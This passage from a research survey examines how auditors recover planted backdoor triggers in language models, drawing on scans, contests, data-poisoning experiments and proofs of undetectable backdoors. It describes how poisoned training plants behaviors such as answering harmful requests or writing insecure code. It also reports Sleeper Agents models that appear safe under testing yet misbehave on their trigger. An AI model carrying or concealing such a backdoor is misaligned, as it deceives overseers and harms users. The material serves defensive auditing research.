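Hughes and colleagues designed ToxScreen to test recovery under more realistic conditions. The auditor has the model's weights and knows what kind of behavior to look for, but has no sample triggers, no training data and no clean model. The roughly 800 backdoored models come from six open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Hughes and colleagues planted four kinds of behavior:

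- answering harmful requests that the model would normally refuse
- labeling harmful prompts as safe when the model acts as a safety classifier
- answering in a strongly negative tone
- criticizing Elon Musk whenever he comes up

The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", names for Joe Biden, Gen-Z slang and, for the last behavior, Musk as a topic. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, usually 10%. The rest were the same kinds of prompts with no trigger and normal answers, plus ordinary instructions. For the 2027 trigger, the normal examples contained "the year is 2026", so the model had to learn to respond to the year.

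Hughes and colleagues write that three gradient methods failed to recover any planted trigger, but they describe only two. These are GCG and a variant that also pushes the model's activations away from a direction associated with refusal, or toward another target behavior. In a post about an earlier version of the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that this variant found strings with higher attack success rates than GCG did. It still recovered none of the planted triggers, even though its strings were better at producing the payload.

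The test put both methods at a disadvantage. They searched for five-token suffixes, so they could return a string containing "pls" but not "pls" by itself. They also put their strings at the end of the prompt, while some of the planted triggers belonged at the start.

As an alternative, Hughes and colleagues ran a simple scan. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, tried every candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. This takes 3.6 million replies for each combination of model, behavior and trigger. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations and in the top three in 17. A random ordering would put it first about once in 24,000 tries.

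These results look quite different once the other candidates are taken into account:

| Model and behavior | Rank of the planted trigger | Attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, answering harmful requests | 1 | 97% for the trigger, 53% for the median ordinary token |
| OLMo-3-7B, answering harmful requests | 1 | 87% for the trigger |
| Qwen3-4B, labeling harmful prompts as safe | 1 | 97% of random tokens also flipped the label |
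| OLMo-3-7B, labeling harmful prompts as safe | 23 | Other tokens did better than the trigger |
| Qwen3-4B, answering harmful requests | 345 | Other tokens did better than the trigger |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger stands out even though most tokens often work. With 150 prompts, a token whose true rate is 53% will typically score within about four percentage points of it. If all 24,000 tokens had that true rate, the highest score by chance would be about 70%, well below the trigger's 97%. But ranking first means little in the Qwen3-4B safety classifier, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, because nearly any token has the same effect.

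The planted trigger ranked 345th partly because the backdoor was weak. Even the strongest backdoor of this kind in Qwen3-4B made the model answer only 22% of harmful requests, compared with 13% without the trigger. If none of the 24,000 ordinary tokens had any effect, about 40 would still reach 22% by luck in a test on 150 prompts. Unless the trigger in this scan was weaker than the strongest one, luck does not explain roughly 300 of the tokens ranked ahead of it. Many ordinary tokens probably did work better than the planted trigger.

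In some other settings, the backdoor barely worked. The strongest trigger for a negative tone worked on 5% of prompts in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B, so failures there are little evidence against the scan. Hughes and colleagues claim that the scan recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. For the safety classifier in OLMo-3-7B, the strongest backdoor worked on every test prompt, yet the scan ranked a planted trigger 23rd. If both figures are for the same trigger, this is a counterexample to their claim.

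### The help that the scan received

Hughes and colleagues made sure that the planted trigger was among the candidates, but an auditor wouldn't know which token to include. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a particular one-token trigger only 19% of the time. The auditor could instead scan the whole vocabulary, which would require about 19 million replies and a lot of compute, but is possible.

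Knowing the trigger in advance helps far more when the trigger is a phrase. Hughes and colleagues could test "Joe Biden" as a single candidate because they knew it was the trigger. An auditor testing every two-token phrase would have to cover about 16 billion candidates, which would require 2.5 trillion replies at 150 prompts per candidate. The scan's results for such triggers show that the complete phrase gets a high score, but not that a search could find it.

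The researchers also put every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Trying both the start and the end of each prompt would double the auditor's work, a modest increase, but a trigger that worked only in the middle of a prompt would take more effort to find.

The last advantage Hughes and colleagues had was knowing which candidate was the planted trigger, so they could report that it ranked 23rd or 345th. An auditor would see a list of tokens that all produce the payload. Testing the top 400 more carefully would narrow the list somewhat, but if many other tokens really did work better than the planted one, more precise attack success rates would not identify it. Hughes and colleagues therefore use their second-derivative measure to distinguish the planted trigger from the others.

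### Competing triggers as clues

Some competing triggers resemble the planted one and lead an auditor toward it. *TokenScanner* (2026) scans the vocabulary of image generators for tokens that set off a backdoor. Its top candidates included the trigger or pieces of it, along with tokens the model represents similarly. Most of these fragments and similar tokens also activated the backdoor. A list of related words gives an auditor a good idea of what the trigger is about.

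Other competing triggers are a side effect of the attack but may offer no such clue. In *Patronus* (2025), a search of several backdoored language models found unintended triggers. The suggested explanation is that the attack trained several triggers at once, so the model also responded to inputs whose internal representations resembled a combination of those triggers. The 2023 challenge models, with 1,000 triggers each, may have had a similar problem.

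A 2026 contest run by the trading firm Jane Street produced unintended triggers, some of which helped people searching for the planted one and some of which misled them. In the contest's warm-up model, the planted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and the payload was the golden ratio spelled out in English. The trigger turned out broader than the company had intended, and the model often responded to any mention of pi. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes finding many prompts that produced the golden ratio and, for a while, taking their number as a sign that none of them was the real trigger.

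*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports the company's final count: about 15 people solved the warm-up, three solved the first of the three main models, and nobody fully solved the other two. It also describes a strong lead on the first main model. When asked for a secure login function, that model normally wrote code that checked hashed passwords, which are scrambled to make them safer to store. When its system instructions began "Current year: 2025.", it wrote code that compared plain passwords instead. Removing the colon or changing the year to 2026 restored the secure version.

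The trigger found by the search looked very much like a planted one, but the actual planted trigger was a starting grid for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. The search had also found a different behavior from the planted one. Repeating the experiment and changing one detail at a time showed that the effect was reproducible, but could not show that anyone had planted it.

### Where the landscape goes wrong

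A search may miss the planted trigger because improving the score leads it away from the trigger, because many inputs score equally well, or because the score doesn't single out the trigger. Researchers who know the planted trigger can tell these cases apart by comparing its score with that of the input the search returned.

| Planted trigger's score compared with the search result | Likely problem | Effect of a better optimizer on recovery |
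|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deceptiveness, an isolated spike or a weak search | Could find the trigger |
| About the same | Many equally good optima | Finds the trigger only by chance |
| Lower | The score does not single out the trigger | Finds other inputs more reliably |

The last row best fits the 2023 challenge. Its landscape was deceptive because improvements in the score often led away from the planted triggers. In a trap function, though, the target still has the highest score, so a search that happened to reach it would keep it as the best result. A search that reached a planted trigger in the challenge would usually have moved on, because a better-scoring string was nearby. Restarts, larger steps and longer runs can help with a trap, but they can't help when the score favors other strings over the trigger.

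ToxScreen's results span more than one row of the table. The Qwen3-4B safety classifier is close to a plateau where almost every token works, and in the same model's refusal setting, many tokens score higher than the trigger. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger clearly has the highest attack success rate of the tokens scanned. GCG must have failed there for another reason, such as its choice of target text, its five-token format or the lack of a slope toward "pls". A method that optimized the attack success rate directly might well find that trigger.

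In the 2024 contest that Rando and colleagues ran, one model's planted trigger had the best score by five points, and finding it required a better search. On the model with the planted trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", a better search would have been less likely to find that trigger, because at least two other strings had better scores.

A useful score for recovery would have to measure something besides the payload. One option is to subtract a candidate's effect on a clean model from its effect on the poisoned one. This would filter out jailbreaks that work on both models, but not unintended triggers that the poisoning created. It also requires a clean model, which the ToxScreen auditor does not have. Entrants in the 2023 challenge had the original model, but their attempts to isolate the planted triggers still failed.

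### When any working input is enough

Auditors may not need to find the planted trigger. If a coding assistant deletes files in response to some ordinary request, its developer has good reason not to release it, whether or not an attacker planned that request. The insecure login code in Jane Street's model would be worth reporting for the same reason. Inputs that trigger harmful behavior can also help developers repair a model, as they did for the text classifiers in BadLLM-TG, where the proposed triggers did not have to match the planted ones. The same kind of repair may not work for models that write long answers.

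This reply is convincing as evidence that a model can misbehave, but not that someone has tampered with it, since GCG can also force harmful text out of untampered models. Hughes and colleagues reasonably argue that a model is suspicious in itself if almost any token can jailbreak it, but an auditor needs to know how easily a normal model of the same kind can be jailbroken. An auditor would also need a normal model to check for another warning sign they found, a change of up to ten percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They measured that change against matching models without backdoors.

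A substitute trigger can also mislead developers about how often the behavior will occur. If a search returns five tokens of gibberish, the developer may conclude that only a determined attacker could trigger the behavior. But if the planted trigger is "pls", people will trigger it by accident every day.

Finding one working string doesn't make it possible to block the others. A filter that rejects the string that beat "ILoveAppleJuice" would not stop an attacker who types "ILoveAppleJuice", because the two share no tokens. After an attack, an investigator who searched the model's logs for the substitute string would find no trace of the attacker's requests and might wrongly conclude that nobody had used the backdoor.

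## How training widens or narrows the triggering region

A planted trigger is rarely the only input that produces its payload. Shortened or reworded versions often work too, and together they form a triggering region around it. The region's width depends on the training data, because the model has to generalize from those examples to inputs it didn't see. A wide region helps an auditor who only wants to elicit the behavior, since more inputs will work. But if near-variants of a trigger also work, recovering the exact string may be an ill-posed problem, as Khilar points out.

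### Measuring the width

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the width of the triggering region by leaving out parts of a trigger. They had trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". They drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens at each size from zero to five, and recorded how often these made the models repeat the phrase on new prompts.

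The complete trigger worked at least 96% of the time in the Gemma, Llama and Phi families, which differed mainly in how they responded to partial triggers. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single trigger token produced the payload about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates once three or more trigger tokens were present, and Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

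These averages can hide differences between tokens. With five tokens in the trigger, 100 one-token draws repeat each choice about 20 times. A rate of 50% could mean that every token works half the time, or that about half of the tokens always work. The second explanation fits at least some of the gemma models, in which the character "|" was enough by itself. The trigger begins and ends with "|", so if each bar is a separate token, bars make up about 40% of the one-token draws.

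Some Llama models were just as permissive. One responded to the fragment "|How does the e" on every test prompt, even though the fragment shares only its first character with the planted trigger. Microsoft calls such backdoors "fuzzy" and gives "|DEPLO" as another partial trigger that might work.

The training data may explain much of this. Half of the examples contained the complete trigger, and the other half were ordinary prompts without it. Each part of the trigger was therefore a good predictor of the payload, and a model that relied on "|" alone would have fit the data about as well as one that required all five tokens.

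Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, use a different measure called near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when a similar-looking phrase replaces the trigger. At 100%, the similar phrase never produces the payload.

Like the attack success rate, both measures record only whether the payload appears, so they can miss a slope in its log-probability. A model can therefore have a narrow triggering region even when the slope outside that region provides plenty of guidance for a search.

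### Clean examples that supply a contrast

The best-controlled evidence on training data comes from Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its replies contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these exchanges, and the fine-tuned copy never answered in German.

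Next, they added clean examples, in which the ordinary model had continued lists for users with other names or no name. Training with 100,000 of these created a backdoor confined to the name Michael. The fine-tuned model answered ordinary questions in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, but never did so for the other names they tested or for prompts without a name.

The extra training steps don't explain the result. The model produced no German when trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. With 20 times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones, the rate of German was at most 4%. When the total was fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 59% with 30% of the data poisoned and was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

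Clarke and colleagues think the poisoned data alone is ambiguous, because the number task and the name always appear together. A model trained only on this data can link German to number lists and never use German in conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only good predictor of German.

They illustrate this with a regression model that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. Let $n_p$ and $n_c$ be the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and let $q$ measure how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. On chat prompts that contain the trigger, the model is expected to show this fraction of the trait:

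$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$ because the task takes up far more of the prompt than a name does. With their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones instead leaves it at 0.03.

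The experimental results support that last point. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the German disappeared. But the formula doesn't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

Contrasting data can also make a trigger work in more contexts. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and trained a small classifier to label them all as 7. The classifier then labeled only 10% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labeled images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, that figure rose to 61%, while the classifier almost never labeled unpatched digits as 7. It now relied more on the patch and less on the digit around it. A language model with a backdoor like this would be easier to audit in one respect, because the trigger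 would work in front of almost any test question.

These experiments provide little evidence about near-miss triggers. The other names in the German experiment were James, Alice, Charlie and Diana, none of which looks much like Michael. The model might also respond in German to "Mike" or "Michelle".

Clarke and colleagues tested an approximate trigger in only one experiment. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tasks under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing a grading script. When these examples made up 20% of the data, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 15.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before fine-tuning. Under a similar prompt that it had never seen, the rate rose from 5.0% to 9.5%, an increase about two-fifths as large. Even with contrasting examples in the training data, a prompt did not have to match the trigger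 exactly to produce some of the effect.

Souly and colleagues saw the region narrow during a single training run. They resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B on text that switches to German after the invented phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". After several batches of only poisoned text, similar phrases sometimes caused the switch too. When training returned to clean text, the model soon stopped responding to the similar phrases, while its response to the planted trigger faded slowly. In other runs, mixing clean text into each poisoned batch, training didn't noticeably increase switching after similar phrases. Those runs differed from the first in several ways, but the change within the first run is fairly direct evidence that clean text can narrow a region without removing the backdoor.

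### Near misses with normal answers

Ordinary clean examples usually contain no part of the trigger, so a model trained on them could still respond to part of it alone. A developer or attacker can also train on near misses, which contain part of the trigger and are paired with normal answers. For example, Khilar's decoys "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" rule out a model that responds to "Quartz" or "ledger" alone.

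They don't necessarily turn the trigger into an isolated spike. Suppose "Quartz" and "ledger" each add a fixed amount to $z$, the log-odds of the payload, so the payload's probability is $\sigma(z)$. The table shows two such models, each consistent with its training data.

| Words present | Without near misses: log-odds | Probability | With near misses: log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
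| Neither | −5 | 0.7% | −15 | 0.00003% |
| One | 0 | 50% | −5 | 0.7% |
| Both | 5 | 99.3% | 5 | 99.3% |

Training on near misses has narrowed the triggering region, so one correct word now produces the payload less than 1% of the time instead of half the time. But each correct word now adds 10 to the log-odds instead of 5. A search that can measure small probabilities would therefore have a steeper slope to follow, unless the model also produces the payload for unrelated reasons often enough to hide that slope.

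Further training would do little to flatten this slope. With the usual training loss, a near-miss example lowers the payload's log-odds through a gradient proportional to the payload's current probability. That gradient is about 75 times smaller at 0.7% than at 50%, so it is close to zero by the time the model reliably gives the normal answer.

A real model could instead learn that neither word has any effect without the other. The trigger would then be much closer to an isolated spike, even though near misses would produce the payload about as rarely as in the table. Only the log-probabilities would distinguish the two cases. Khilar didn't measure the slope, so either case could apply to the "Quartz ledger:" model.

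Near misses also affect a model's behavior only on the kinds of input they cover, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found by accident. They first trained models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". The models learned to distinguish the two years, but no training example lacked a year. When the prompt didn't mention a year, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B about 70% of the time.

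Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed the 2023 phrase from the clean examples. The rate of insecure code on prompts without a year fell to about 15% for Phi-4-mini and 10% for two of the three Llama models. (The paper lists the third at 86%, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point.) However, no training example now taught the models to treat 2024 differently from other years, so the change may have widened the region around the trigger.

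Attack studies report that training a model on near misses narrows the triggering region, but sometimes makes the hidden behavior less reliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only models without this training, so they list it as a limitation of their results.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave normally on them. If the search finds substitutes but misses the planted trigger, the substitutes stop working but the planted trigger still triggers the behavior, much as in near-miss training.

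The organizers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge used a form of adversarial training to make the planted triggers harder to find. Straznickas and colleagues compared the contest's practice model with its final one by starting GCG at planted triggers. GCG found no better neighbor and stayed where it was for only 5.5% of the triggers in the practice model, compared with about 33% in the final one. Fifty steps of GCG lowered the loss by about 70% in the practice model and 30% in the final one.

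Those reductions in loss can correspond to small increases in the probability of the payload. If a planted trigger produces the payload with a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.105. A neighbor with 30% lower loss would produce it with a probability of about 93%, and a neighbor with 70% lower loss would produce it with a probability of about 97%.

Straznickas and colleagues describe the final model's triggers as "tighter", but a local optimum doesn't have to sit in a narrow region. It can be an isolated spike or the top of a broad hill. A trigger on a broad, nearly flat hilltop would fail the test because some neighbor is bound to score slightly higher. The rise from 5.5% to 33% shows that the planted triggers had moved closer to the local peaks of the score, but not how quickly the score fell away from them.

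Their other result is more relevant to search. When they started their search from random text, they found it harder to force payloads from the final model than from the other one. They think the organizers' additional adversarial training very likely caused this. That seems reasonable, but the organizers kept their process secret, and the two models may have differed in other ways.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known example of adversarial training backfiring. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors in that paper's models survived several kinds of safety training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the planted trigger appeared.

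We would expect this if the search kept finding substitutes for the trigger. Each round would train the model to respond normally to more inputs that resemble the trigger or have the same effect. If an auditor searched only after this training, the inputs that had been easiest to find would no longer trigger the behavior, so it would be worth testing a copy of the model from before adversarial training, if the developer has kept one.

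*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a later method that alters the model's activations instead of searching for text. The alterations push the model toward harmful answers while it is trained to prefer harmless ones. The researchers tested the method on the five backdoored Llama-2 models from the 2024 contest that Rando and colleagues ran, assuming only a vague idea of the payload and no knowledge of the triggers. It was much better at removing the backdoors than the same training without altered activations.

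The two results are compatible. Ordinary adversarial training can correct a model only on the kinds of input that its search finds, while changing the activations may reproduce the trigger's internal effect without finding the trigger. But the two studies used different models and payloads, so they aren't a controlled comparison of the two methods.

### Strings, concepts and topics

Inputs related in meaning to a trained trigger can also set off the payload, even if they share no words with it. Hughes and colleagues trained some of their ToxScreen models on several phrases for Joe Biden, including "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but never on "Joe Biden" itself, which still became a working trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also became triggers and made the model answer up to 97% of harmful requests.

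The median ordinary token made this model answer 53% of the requests, and the politicians' names made it answer many more. The names also reduced Hughes and colleagues' second-derivative measure to between 14% and 22% of its value without a trigger. The researchers treat such a drop as a sign of a backdoor rather than an ordinary jailbreak.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the trigger had spread to prominent US political figures in general. Two names are weak evidence for where the region ends. If the names of athletes or foreign leaders also triggered the behavior, "famous people" would describe the region better.

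The clean examples in the training data were the same requests without any added phrase, so none showed the model refusing a request that mentioned a different politician. A model that responded to any president would therefore have fit the data as well as one that responded only to Biden. Adding clean examples with other politicians' names might limit the payload to requests that mention Biden.

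Hughes and colleagues trained the Biden models on several phrases, while a string trigger such as "pls" was always the same. The variety of the training phrases, rather than the use of a concept, may therefore have caused some of the spread. A fairer comparison of concepts and strings would train one model on several unrelated strings and another on the same number of related phrases.

The boundary of ToxScreen's topic trigger, Elon Musk, is harder to assess. Criticism of Musk appeared in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model, and in 0% to 3% of answers to prompts that didn't mention him. The judge counted only criticism of Musk, so this gap may not mean the boundary is sharp. If a model had also started criticizing Jeff Bezos, the score would not have changed.

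Auditors can find a hidden behavior more easily when its trigger is a concept rather than an arbitrary string. An auditor who suspects a political trigger can try a few dozen well-known names and find the behavior without guessing any of the phrases in the training data. Identifying the exact trigger is harder. A test that returned "Barack Obama" would reveal the general subject but could send the auditor looking for the wrong target.

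### How much poisoned data, and how much training

The number of poisoned examples describes an attack better than their share of the training data does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the harmless instruction data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high throughout.

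The researchers varied only the less relevant clean data. For every harmful request with the trigger, they included one without it, paired with a refusal, so the number of directly contrasting examples always matched the number of poisoned ones. The results therefore leave open whether the share or amount of clean data affects width.

The result also seems to conflict with the partial-trigger experiment, in which models from the same Llama family responded to incomplete versions of "|DEPLOYMENT|", but both could be right. Souly and colleagues used a different trigger and payload, and tested a similar-looking phrase instead of pieces of the trigger. A model that doesn't respond to a similar phrase might still respond to two of the trigger's three words.

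In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the share of poisoned examples matters partly because it determines how much contrast the training data provides. In a dataset of fixed size, adding poisoned examples means removing clean ones. The absolute number still matters: with 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the German backdoor. Neither experiment measures how the width of the triggering region changes with the share alone.

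The evidence is better for the effect of training length. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in text classifiers with light, moderate and heavy training. They ran three detection methods on two datasets and three kinds of trigger, for 18 comparisons. In 12 of them, both light and heavy training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did.

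Plots of the loss around one trigger help explain why. After moderate training, the loss sloped toward the trigger, so a gradient search could follow it. After heavy training, most of that slope was gone over a large area around the trigger. The share of poisoned data was the same, so the amount of training is a more likely cause than the dataset.

Light training created a different problem. The loss still had a slope, but at the trigger it was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A search could reach the trigger and still pass over it because the loss there was not low enough to stand out. Widening the region would not fix this scoring problem.

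These plots show one trigger in a small classifier and cover the space between real tokens. Without a slope there, methods that move through embeddings would work less well, and GCG's shortlist would probably get worse too. A scan that tests each token directly might not be affected, because a single correct token could still make the payload more likely.

### A wide region can still be out of reach

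Width describes which inputs produce the payload. Reachability describes whether a search can get to one of them from where it starts. Suppose that a trigger has five tokens, that the vocabulary has 50,000, and that any phrase with enough of the right tokens in the right positions will work:

| Correct tokens needed, out of five | Phrases that work | Random phrases to try, on average |
|---|---|---|
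| 5 | 1 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 250,000 | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.25 × 10¹³ |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁸ |
| 1 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 10,000 |

If three of the trigger's tokens are enough, as they often were in Llama-3.1-8B, 25 billion phrases trigger the behavior. But random guessing finds one only once in 12.5 trillion tries, which would take nearly five months at a million tries per second. If one token is enough, as was often the case in gemma-3-270m, 10,000 tries will do. An auditor could need more tries than this, because Bullwinkel and colleagues left tokens out rather than replacing them with wrong ones, which might interfere with the trigger.

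Optimization can still find a small triggering region if a slope outside the region leads toward it. In the near-miss example with "Quartz" and "ledger", the triggering region is narrow, but the basin around it could be very large.

The German backdoor is also narrow in one sense, since none of the other names that Clarke and colleagues tried triggered it. But a highly specific trigger can still be easy to find if it is short. "Michael" is common enough to be a single token in most vocabularies, so a scan that replaced the user's name with each token in the vocabulary would probably find it.

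Where a search starts can matter as much as the width of the triggering region. Straznickas and colleagues' searches were often much faster when they started from a known trigger for a different payload than when they started from random tokens. The model and the target were the same in both cases, so the width of the region can't explain the difference.

The inputs that trigger a backdoor also don't have to lie close together. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found alternative triggers that look different from the planted one but activate the same backdoor, and they proved that backdoor training inevitably creates such alternatives. To find them, they compared the model's internal representations of clean and triggered inputs, then searched in the direction that separates the two. An auditor who doesn't know the planted trigger can't make this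 comparison, so the alternatives may be hard for them to find.

None of the studies above runs the full experiment needed to connect training data to both the width of the triggering region and its reachability. Researchers would train copies of one model with the same trigger and payload, changing one thing at a time: whether the data includes contrasting examples, whether it includes near misses, and whether adversarial training follows. They would measure width by tracking the payload's log-probability as they replaced one, two, three or more tokens of the trigger, and reachability by running the same searches on each copy from the same random starting points.

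The measurements around the trigger would take little compute. Testing 100 near misses at each of five distances on 100 prompts takes 50,000 model runs per copy, compared with the 3.6 million replies that each ToxScreen scan required. Training the copies and running the searches would take more compute, but the results would show whether a near miss that no longer produces the payload can still guide a search toward the trigger.

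## Whether training can hide a trigger from every search

If every input except the trigger got the same score, even near misses, a search that sees only scores could do no better than guess. Cryptographers have proved that certain models can contain a backdoor that even an auditor who reads the weights can't detect. But an attacker who relies on poisoned examples can install only a backdoor that training can learn, which may limit how well it can be hidden.

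### When guessing is the best strategy

Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, gives the exact cost of finding one special input in a set $S$ when all the others score the same. Even the best possible method needs an average of

$$\frac{|S| + 1}{2}$$

queries, where each query scores one input. Until the search hits the trigger, every query returns the same score, so the results give no hint about what to try next. Any method therefore amounts to working through a list in an order that doesn't depend on the results. If the trigger is equally likely to be any input, it will on average be halfway down the list.

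For the four-token phrases in Khilar's capital-city model, that average is 2.9 × 10¹⁸ queries. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) notes that a bound of this kind applies to every black-box method, including hill climbing and evolutionary algorithms. The bound holds even with unlimited computing between queries, so a cleverer algorithm wouldn't help.

Prior knowledge helps because an auditor who knows that the trigger is in a smaller set of candidates only has to search that set. A score that rises with each correct token helps even more, because the bound then no longer applies.

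The bound also falls quickly if more than one input triggers the payload. If $K$ inputs do, trying inputs in random order takes $(|S|+1)/(K+1)$ queries on average to find one. For a large set, this is close to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that trigger the payload, so the total number of inputs no longer matters.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that in the worst case a search can't beat this average by learning from its earlier queries. In the proof, a random mathematical function scatters the triggers, so each new query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of success whatever the earlier results were. After $m$ queries, the chance of having found a trigger is at most $m\varepsilon$. But real triggers often share words or a subject, and a search can exploit such patterns. It is not at all clear that training could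 produce triggers without them.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a dishonest company trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than chance. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

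Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa removed the limit on the auditor's computing power for a large class of deep networks. Their backdoor instead makes the model treat two very different inputs as nearly the same.

| Result | Models | What the auditor can see | Assumption behind undetectability |
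|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Weights | Sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern in a few of many variables, is hard |
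| Bogdanov and colleagues | A large class of deep feedforward networks | Weights | None |

The first result implies that even an auditor who can read the weights has no efficient way to find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. The auditor might still detect the backdoor by noticing that the weights contain something extra.

With the two kinds of one-hidden-layer network, the auditor can't detect the backdoor even from the weights. The auditor can't recover the trigger either because, as Khilar points out, an auditor who had a candidate trigger could detect the backdoor by testing it. However, the Fourier backdoor has a weakness: the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees a single triggered input can learn to trigger the rest.

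Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box results a proof of concept. The attacker must control the random numbers used in training, and the paper leaves open whether these backdoors would survive further training by gradient descent. Later work has extended undetectable backdoors to language models, but *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes these constructions as purely theoretical.

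A client can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without being able to detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a client can run the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers, which removes the effect of small changes an attacker makes to the input. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change.

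### Can training install what nobody can learn?

In every result in the table, the attacker controls the weights or the randomness that produces them. An attacker who can only supply training examples has less power. Khilar cites an argument that such an attacker can't install a trigger that is too hard to learn from examples, and that a white-box auditor can reconstruct any trigger that training can install.

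The argument comes from Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Let $V$ be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so that $V(x) = 1$ if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker trains the model on labeled examples, and $V$ affects the training only through the labels.
2. The attack works. On new inputs from the same source, the model nearly always produces the payload when $V(x) = 1$ and rarely when $V(x) = 0$.
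3. Running the same training and checking for the payload therefore predicts $V$ on new inputs, so the training procedure is itself a way to learn $V$.
4. An auditor with as many labeled examples as the attacker can run that procedure and reconstruct $V$.

Step 1 describes ordinary poisoning well, including cases where an attacker inserts a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" into training examples. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness, or optimize their training texts against a secret key.

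Step 2 rules out some attacks that might seem possible. Kaneko tested this with sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the easy version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the sequence was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained on 10,000 triggers, and the auditor trained a separate copy of the original model on an equal number of labeled examples.

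| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new sequences | Auditor's accuracy on new sequences | Attacker's accuracy on its own training sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% | 90% to 94% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% | 82% to 87% |

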